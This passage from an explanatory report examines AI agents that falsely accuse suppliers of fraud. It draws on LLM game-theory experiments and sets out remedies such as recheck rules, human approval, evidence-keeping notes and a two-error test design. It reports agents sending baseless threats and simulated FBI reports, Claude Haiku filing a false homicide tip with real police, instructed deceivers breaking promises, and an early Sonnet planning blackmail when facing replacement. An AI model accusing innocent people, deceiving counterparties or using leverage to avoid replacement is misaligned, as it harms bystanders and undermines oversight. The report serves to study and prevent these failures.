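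Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that reported the $2 fee, most often matched unconditional cooperation (31.7%), followed by win-stay, lose-shift (29.6%). These labels are weak evidence about forgiveness because three of the four strategies produce identical moves in a game where nobody defects. Huynh and colleagues added errors only to the classifier's training data, not to the models' own games, and they concede that ten rounds may be too few to reveal forgiving strategies.

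They also report that the language of the prompt changed how models played, but the details are unreliable. The main text links Vietnamese prompts to more constant defection, while the appendix links them to the most unconditional cooperation. The appendix may use a different labelling method, in which case the method affects the results more than the language does.

### Games with real slips

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of the supplier's broken-down van. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In each round, software had a 10% chance of reversing each player's chosen move, so a player who saw a defection couldn't be sure that the other had chosen it. Only some pairs could send each other messages.

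In one silent game between two players with no special instructions, both cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". The other retaliated, and they fell out of step much as two tit-for-tat players would, with one returning to cooperation while the other punished the earlier defection. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was "unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and they defected for the rest of the game. The original defection was deliberate, so the partner wasn't wrong to treat it as deliberate. Both players erred later by taking the other's retaliation as a sign of what it would always do.

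Messages helped players recover from mutual defection. Players with no special instructions returned to cooperation 22% of the time when they could write to each other, compared with 9% when they couldn't. In one game, a player wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped both could cooperate from then on, and by round 18 they were cooperating again. Telling the other player what to expect was enough, without explaining or excusing the defection.

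The same channel also helped players whom the researchers had instructed to deceive. These players broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for players with no special instructions, and their promises barely predicted their next move. In a four-player game with a shared resource, messages raised a lone deceiver's earnings among three benevolent players from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round. Players in that game cannot shut out a single deceiver, whereas the victim in a two-player game can at least stop cooperating.

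An accident rate of 10% also gives every cheat a plausible excuse. A shop in the same position would do better to count a partner's defections than to weigh the wording of each message. A partner that defects only by accident will do so in about one round in ten, so five defections in ten rounds would be very hard to explain as accidents.

### An apology with a refund

A supplier who has let a customer down can offer compensation as well as an apology. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether this difference affects how four models behave: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a game had gone, for example that one had cheated the other. Each copy decided whether to apologise and chose a reason from a list. After seeing the other's decision, each made its next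 move. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take on some of the other's penalty.

After GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated and then paid compensation, both copies went on to cooperate. With Claude and Mistral, compensated apologies did not lead to mutual cooperation. Mistral apologised when it was the one that had been cheated, then kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. Claude apologised even when both sides had cooperated.

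An agent's apology is therefore poor evidence of what it will do next, including for the agent that receives it. Compensation should be better evidence, because a cheat loses money by paying it, but in this experiment it restored cooperation for only two of the four models. Every model played against itself, so the results don't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to compensation from Claude.

The list of reasons for apologising included remorse, repairing trust and future advantage. It did not cover whether the player thought the other player had cheated on purpose, although the experiment could easily have included that question.

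### Retaliation without blame

A tit-for-tat program punishes every defection without any information about motives. A language model may likewise stop cooperating because it is following a rule, predicts another loss or is taking advantage of a trusting partner. None of these reasons meets the second condition for hostile attribution, which is that the agent's text blames someone for acting on purpose.

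Models' written reasons can help distinguish a forecast of defection from a claim of hostile intent. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 of these reasons. In one, an OpenAI model facing a program that had defected five times in a row wrote that this indicated "a preference for defecting", and defected too. The model was making a reasonable forecast, not claiming that the opponent wanted to do harm. Gemma's statement that its partner was unlikely to cooperate again is also a forecast.

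Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models label a tenth of the reasons, but only for whether they mentioned the length of the game or the opponent's strategy. About three quarters discussed the opponent. Nobody has counted how often the playing models called a defection a betrayal and how often they considered that it might be a mistake, though the researchers have published the data.

Such a count would still miss some cases, because a model may not write down what drives its choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested two classifiers on promises made by their deceptive players. The classifier that used the players' private reasoning could not distinguish promises the player intended to break from sincere ones. The one that used the model's internal activations separated them perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere.

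These games also leave out much of what matters in a dispute with a supplier. Players can only cooperate or defect, so they can't open a courier's notice, ask for a tracking number or write to the FBI. A defection is normally an attempt to score points, which is selfish at worst, so a model can accurately call its opponent selfish without accusing it of malice.

Dodge's puzzle experiment suggests a better design. A researcher could have the partner defect in round 5 of every game and vary only what the model is told: that the partner chose to defect, that a software fault reversed the partner's move, or nothing. Before its next move, the model would write down its explanation for the defection. If it retaliated as often after the software fault as after the deliberate choice, blame could not explain the retaliation. If it did not retaliate after the fault but called the unexplained defection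 deliberate, it would be making the same error as Dodge's aggressive boys.

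## Prompts, checks and training that might reduce false accusations

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a change to an agent makes it accuse fewer innocent suppliers. Companies have tried some likely remedies on related problems, such as careless price quotes and blackmail, but other remedies are only proposals. They range from changing what the agent knows before it blames anybody to changing how its developer trains it.

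### Getting the facts in front of the agent

The run that ended with a report to the FBI began when an agent took an order's delivery date to mean that the order had arrived. Three additions might have prevented that.

- **A clock.** The agent already knew the date, so a clock would have helped only if the supplier had also promised an hour. With a delivery due by 5 p.m., an empty storage room at 7 a.m. has an obvious explanation.
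- **An order-status tool.** A listing marked "in transit" would have contradicted the agent's belief that the goods were there. In Haiku's run the listing would have read "delivered", leaving no reason to threaten the supplier.
- **A rule to recheck before blaming anyone.** The agent would have to repeat the failed step and look up the disputed fact. A second attempt to restock that afternoon would have worked.

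Sonnet could already look up its storage inventory, though, and didn't, so it would be safer for software to do the checking. The email tool could hold any message that alleges theft or fraud, fetch the order record and the storage list, and show both to the agent before having it confirm or cancel the message. A classifier could pick out these messages, and it could be oversensitive because a false alarm would only lead to an extra lookup.

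Anthropic tried something similar in the second phase of its office shop, when it gave Claudius a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and a tool for setting reminders. The shop did better, but Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions, and it measured business results rather than accusations.

Better facts wouldn't have stopped every case. Rathbun had the maintainer's real reason in front of it and made up a worse one.

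### Asking for innocent explanations

A prompt could tell the agent to list innocent explanations before it considers wrongdoing, and to write down what it would find if each were true. For Haiku's missing stock, the list might have looked like this:

| Explanation | What the agent would find |
|---|---|
| The goods came after the last check | They are in storage |
| The courier is late | The tracking number works and shows a parcel on its way |
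| The supplier sent them to the wrong address | The tracking record shows a delivery somewhere else |
| The supplier took the money | After a week, no goods and no working tracking number |

The second column matters more because it gives the agent something to look up for each explanation. Without it, an agent could list the explanations and then ignore them.

Nobody seems to have tested this instruction on an agent with a late order. The closest result is that GPT-4 resumed cooperating in a repeated game after being told that the other player can make mistakes. The whistleblower study offers weaker evidence. Gemma's rating of Dr Bauer's concern for others rose by 0.27 on the study's scale when Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that his own patients were at risk. So an innocent reason in the text can change how a model explains an act, but Wu and Shi supplied that reason, and an agent would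 have to think of one itself.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. Models readily use a grievance that is already in the text, so asking "Could this supplier be cheating?" might create the suspicion it is meant to test. Asking "What could explain this?" seems safer.

Banning hostile words would probably achieve less. An agent forbidden to write "fraud" could send a polite email but leave its stock in storage, because it would still believe the goods never came. Wu and Shi make a similar point about the opposite bias. Correcting a model's answers can close a gap between what it represents and what it reports, but can't fix the representation.

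Operators can also remove lines that encourage confrontation, such as those in Rathbun's personality file. Anthropic found that better prompts reduced a different problem, Claudius's unwise discounts, although customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

### Notes that keep the evidence

Haiku's old emails kept the accusation in its context window long after the evidence had probably dropped out. A better summary would keep the evidence and leave out the accusation, for example "Paid supplier $272.50. Storage empty when last checked, 40 days ago." This is shorter than one of Haiku's letters and makes it clear that Haiku should check storage again.

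This is still a proposal. The experiment on GPT-5.2's conversations supports it indirectly, since replacing the model's earlier replies with unrelated text removed the faults it had been carrying over. Unlike unrelated text, a summary could carry those faults over. If the agent writes its own, it may record "supplier stole the goods" as a fact, making the accusation look even more reliable than it did in an angry email. Software could instead copy dated entries from the payment, order and storage records and keep the agent's opinions in a separate list.

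OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a model's own earlier messages no authority, so they can't change how it interprets its instructions. Haiku needed a similar rule for facts, so that it wouldn't treat an accusation in its own old email as evidence.

The notes must keep real evidence of cheating, such as a supplier that took $400 and sent nothing, but they can leave out that the agent once called the matter "nuclear".

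### A person approves the accusation

The scaffolding could also hold an agent's legal threats, public accusations and reports to the authorities until a person approves them. This could protect people the agent wrongly suspects, though it would not correct the agent's belief.

Andon Labs has used human review on other messages. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked one of its agents for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. Andon Labs says the email failed human review and was never sent. The email was absurd rather than hostile, but the same review would have caught a demand for $30,926.50.

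The emails to the FBI were only simulated, but in July 2026 a model sent a false tip to real police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page described an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police said that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. The model accused no specific person, so this wasn't a hostile attribution.

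Requiring approval makes the agent wait, and one of Andon Labs' agents declared its payment system annihilated after half an hour without a reply from staff. A message such as "A person will read this by 9 a.m. tomorrow" might prevent that. People can also stop reading what they approve. In the Model Spec, OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. It would therefore be better to let the agent send ordinary queries, such as one about a late parcel, without approval and hold only threats and reports for review.

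The reviewer also needs to see the evidence. Haiku's letter itemised its claim, so it might look reasonable to a busy person who had not seen the storage list. Requiring approval does nothing if the person doesn't want to be involved, like the operator who told Rathbun to respond without asking.

### Procedures worked better than a manager

Anthropic says required procedures were among the changes that helped Claudius most. When Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, it tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares these procedures to checklists that help employees avoid mistakes their predecessors made. A checklist for accusations would work the same way, though nobody has reported trying one.

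The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash called the idea "brilliant". Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model.

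A supervisor agent can miss many false accusations when it lacks the same facts as the agent it checks. In a hypothetical case, suppose an agent drafts 100 false accusations, and its supervisor catches 80% of those it has enough information to judge. If it can judge all of them, 20 get through. But if 70 depend on a fact that neither agent has looked up, such as a parcel sitting in storage, the supervisor can judge only 30. It catches 24, and 76 get through. A supervisor that checks the storage would therefore help much more than one that only thinks hard about the emails.

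Andon Labs runs agents that watch its shop agents for obvious misbehaviour. To save money, these monitors see only a short stretch of messages, and they often can't tell whether a shop agent is telling the truth. A reasoning model also reviews longer histories afterwards, which could uncover a false accusation, but only after the supplier had received it.

A well-timed question may help an agent more than a permanent manager does. Andon Labs found that an agent made better decisions after staff and friendly customers, who could see what it had overlooked, reminded it of its profit goal and asked whether its plan was feasible. Asking Haiku when it had last looked in storage might have been enough to prevent a false accusation.

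### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers can also try to change the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models on written principles, which now address some of the judgments a model makes between noticing a problem, such as a late parcel, and calling the police. The versions compared here are Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) and the October 2025 Model Spec, which OpenAI has since updated.

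| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the doubt | Assume that a business deploying the model has a plausible reason for an odd instruction | Assume that users mean well |
| Treatment of outsiders | Be honest and considerate to the other side in a negotiation, without representing its interests | Prefer actions that cause little disruption, including to non-users, and consider whether a counterparty is trustworthy |
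| Reporting wrongdoing | Prefer raising concerns or declining to continue, and act alone only when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes extremely high | Never adopt whistleblowing or vigilantism as a goal |

Both companies give the most benefit of the doubt to the people who instruct the model. They ask it to treat suppliers with courtesy and care, but not to presume that suppliers are innocent. The presumption Anthropic grants to businesses that instruct Claude would also suit suppliers and billers. Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee who assumes there is a business reason for an unexplained instruction. The same employee would probably assume there was a reason for an unexplained $2 charge too.

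Anthropic also allows Claude to treat another AI agent with suspicion once its ill intent becomes clear. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have restrained Haiku, because Haiku evidently treated its supplier's ill intent as clear.

Anthropic gives several reasons for a model to be cautious about reporting if it finds evidence of massive fraud by the business it works for. The model may not know the legitimate explanation for something that looks suspicious, and often can't check it or consult a colleague. Somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Many copies of the model could make the same mistake. A series of plausible steps can also lead to a harmful conclusion, much as Sonnet went from seeing an empty storage room to concluding that a federal crime had occurred.

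These reasons apply at least as strongly to suppliers, because an agent usually knows less about a supplier's business than about its client's. However, Anthropic's advice is mainly about not departing from what the client wants, and an agent that threatens a supplier may believe it is doing what the client wants.

OpenAI's rule is stricter because neither developers nor users can override it, but it also has an exception. A model may consider enforcing the law when this is strictly a means of following its instructions, and a police report could fit that exception if an agent has been told to protect its owner's money. Preventing the report would then depend on OpenAI's rules on side effects, which list sending emails as a side effect and require actions to be proportionate to the objective.

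Both companies also want their models to behave as if the consequences may be real, even when they seem to be in a test. Under that rule, Claude Fable 5.2 should have treated a supplier's bankruptcy as genuine, whatever it suspected about the simulation.

The companies give different reasons for restraint. OpenAI appeals to human autonomy in *Our approach to the Model Spec* and says it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality" through its models. Anthropic's argument about missing information is more useful against false accusations, because it gives the agent a reason to doubt its own evidence.

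Neither document shows that behaviour has changed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow its principles. Training does seem to have changed a related behaviour, blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail in its tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil, and says newer models no longer do it. But Claude models in 2026 still lied to simulated suppliers, so removing one kind of misconduct doesn't remove every kind.

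### Lowering the pressure

Interventions might also target a model's internal state when it writes an accusation. Anthropic's interpretability team examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and identified a pattern of internal activity that it labelled "desperation". According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, the pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it drafted a plan to use what it had learned about an executive's affair.

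The blackmail result suggests an experiment on false accusations, although the blackmail wasn't one itself, because the affair was real within the story. Sonnet wrote to the FBI after wrongly concluding that its business had collapsed, and Haiku made its largest demands when it thought it was ruined. Researchers could rerun cases like these in a model whose internals they can inspect, weaken the desperation pattern just before the agent writes to the supplier, and see whether the agent sends a query instead of a threat. If the pattern reliably rises before an accusation, it could also trigger an automatic check of the storage.

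This kind of steering can have side effects. When Wu and Shi reduced the representation of concern for others in Gemma, its ratings of self-interest and intent to harm, which were already too low, also fell. An agent steered away from desperation might likewise become less alert to real trouble.

Removing the pressure from the prompt would be easier. Andon Labs' simulation left Sonnet to work out when its business would go bankrupt. A line saying that the balance would cover the fee for another 238 days would have removed the false deadline. The threats of shutdown in some tests could also be removed. In its constitution, Anthropic argues that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse because fear distorts judgement, and it hopes that Claude will act from security instead. It's uncertain how far this applies to a model, but accurate information about the account balance would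 be useful either way.

### Teaching people to consider an accident

Psychologists have tried to train children to assume hostile intent less often, with mixed results. In a 1993 trial, Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham randomly assigned African-American schoolboys to lessons about intent, an unrelated training programme or no programme. The lessons taught them to look for signs of what another child meant, and to treat a mishap as an accident when they couldn't tell. Aggressive boys who took the lessons then assumed hostility less often, both in stories and in a staged encounter. Their teachers also rated them as less aggressive, but the effect on formal discipline at school was less consistent.

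Fast Track, a much larger trial that Dodge helped to run, assigned 891 high-risk children either to a comparison group or to ten years of support, which included social-skills lessons, help for parents and tutoring. The support reduced antisocial behaviour, but changes in three habits of thought, one of them hostile attribution, accounted for only about 27% of the reduction. Computer exercises that reward people for choosing the friendlier reading of an ambiguous cue have had less effect.

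It's hard to know whether any of this would transfer to models. Models already attribute less malice to strangers than people do, so training them on more short stories might only reinforce something they do well. The agents that made accusations had usually missed a fact and then reasoned from what they had already written. A closer equivalent to Hudley and Graham's lessons would be to train a model on traces in which an agent with a missing order checks the storage and asks the supplier before deciding. Some of those suppliers should turn out to be frauds, or the model may learn to always assume innocence.

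### Would charitable agents be easier to cheat?

The main objection to these measures is that a more charitable agent is easier to cheat. The objection is serious because the agents in offices gave customers absurd discounts, and Opus 4.8 spent over $9,000 on a fraudulent membership. Simply telling these agents to assume good faith could make them worse.

The missing-parcel example shows the difference between assuming good faith and checking. Out of 1,000 orders, 20 go to fraudulent suppliers, and another 196 from honest suppliers have not arrived by the promised morning. As before, each false accusation costs $200 and each fraud the agent lets off costs $50.

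| What the agent does | Honest suppliers accused | Frauds let off | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses every late supplier that morning | 196 | 0 | $39,200 |
| Tosses a coin for each late supplier | 98 | 10 | $20,100 |
| Never accuses anyone | 0 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Asks for a tracking number, waits two days, then accuses those with neither a number nor a delivery | 2 | 1 | $450 |

An agent that becomes more charitable without learning anything new moves down the first three rows, accusing fewer honest suppliers but missing more frauds. An agent that checks has better information, so it avoids most errors of both kinds. It still accuses two honest suppliers. Never accusing anyone would avoid that, but if each missed fraud cost $2,000, it would cost $40,000 in total, compared with $2,400 for checking.

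Checking works less well when dishonest suppliers can fake the evidence. If half of them could supply a convincing tracking number, the agent would let off ten of them and the total would rise to $900, only slightly better than never accusing anyone. The agent would then need evidence the supplier doesn't control, such as its own storage list or the courier's records.

### A test that scores both errors

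A fair test of any remedy has to count both false accusations and missed frauds. It could start from a saved trace of a simulated shop on the morning when an order is missing. The agent would have the same history and loss in every version, but software would choose a different hidden cause: the goods are in storage, the courier is late, the supplier made a mistake, the supplier went bankrupt, or the supplier is a fraud. The agent would then carry on for two simulated weeks, with tools it could use to find the cause.

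The agent would make a false accusation if it told anyone that an honest supplier had tried to cheat or harm it. It would miss a fraud if it paid the dishonest supplier again or let the deadline for recovering the money pass. A refund request that says only that the goods haven't arrived would count as dealing with the fraud, since an agent doesn't need to accuse anyone to get its money back.

The researchers would add one remedy at a time, which Anthropic didn't do in its shop. They would also vary two other things:

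- **The share of frauds**, perhaps 0%, 2% and 30%, with the agent told which applies.
- **The agent's history**, either a plain record of what happened or the same facts told through weeks of its own furious emails. A remedy that works only on a calm agent wouldn't have helped Haiku.

This would take far more runs than the five per model in the original vending test. Suppose a remedy halves the rate of false accusations, from 10% of honest late orders to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 honest late orders with the remedy and 430 without it, each in a separate run, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Starting from a saved trace would make this practical, because each run would cover two weeks rather than a year.

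Results should report the rates of false accusations and missed frauds separately, because a false accusation may leave a small shop without its only supplier but do little harm to a large one. A remedy would pass if it reduced false accusations without increasing missed frauds.
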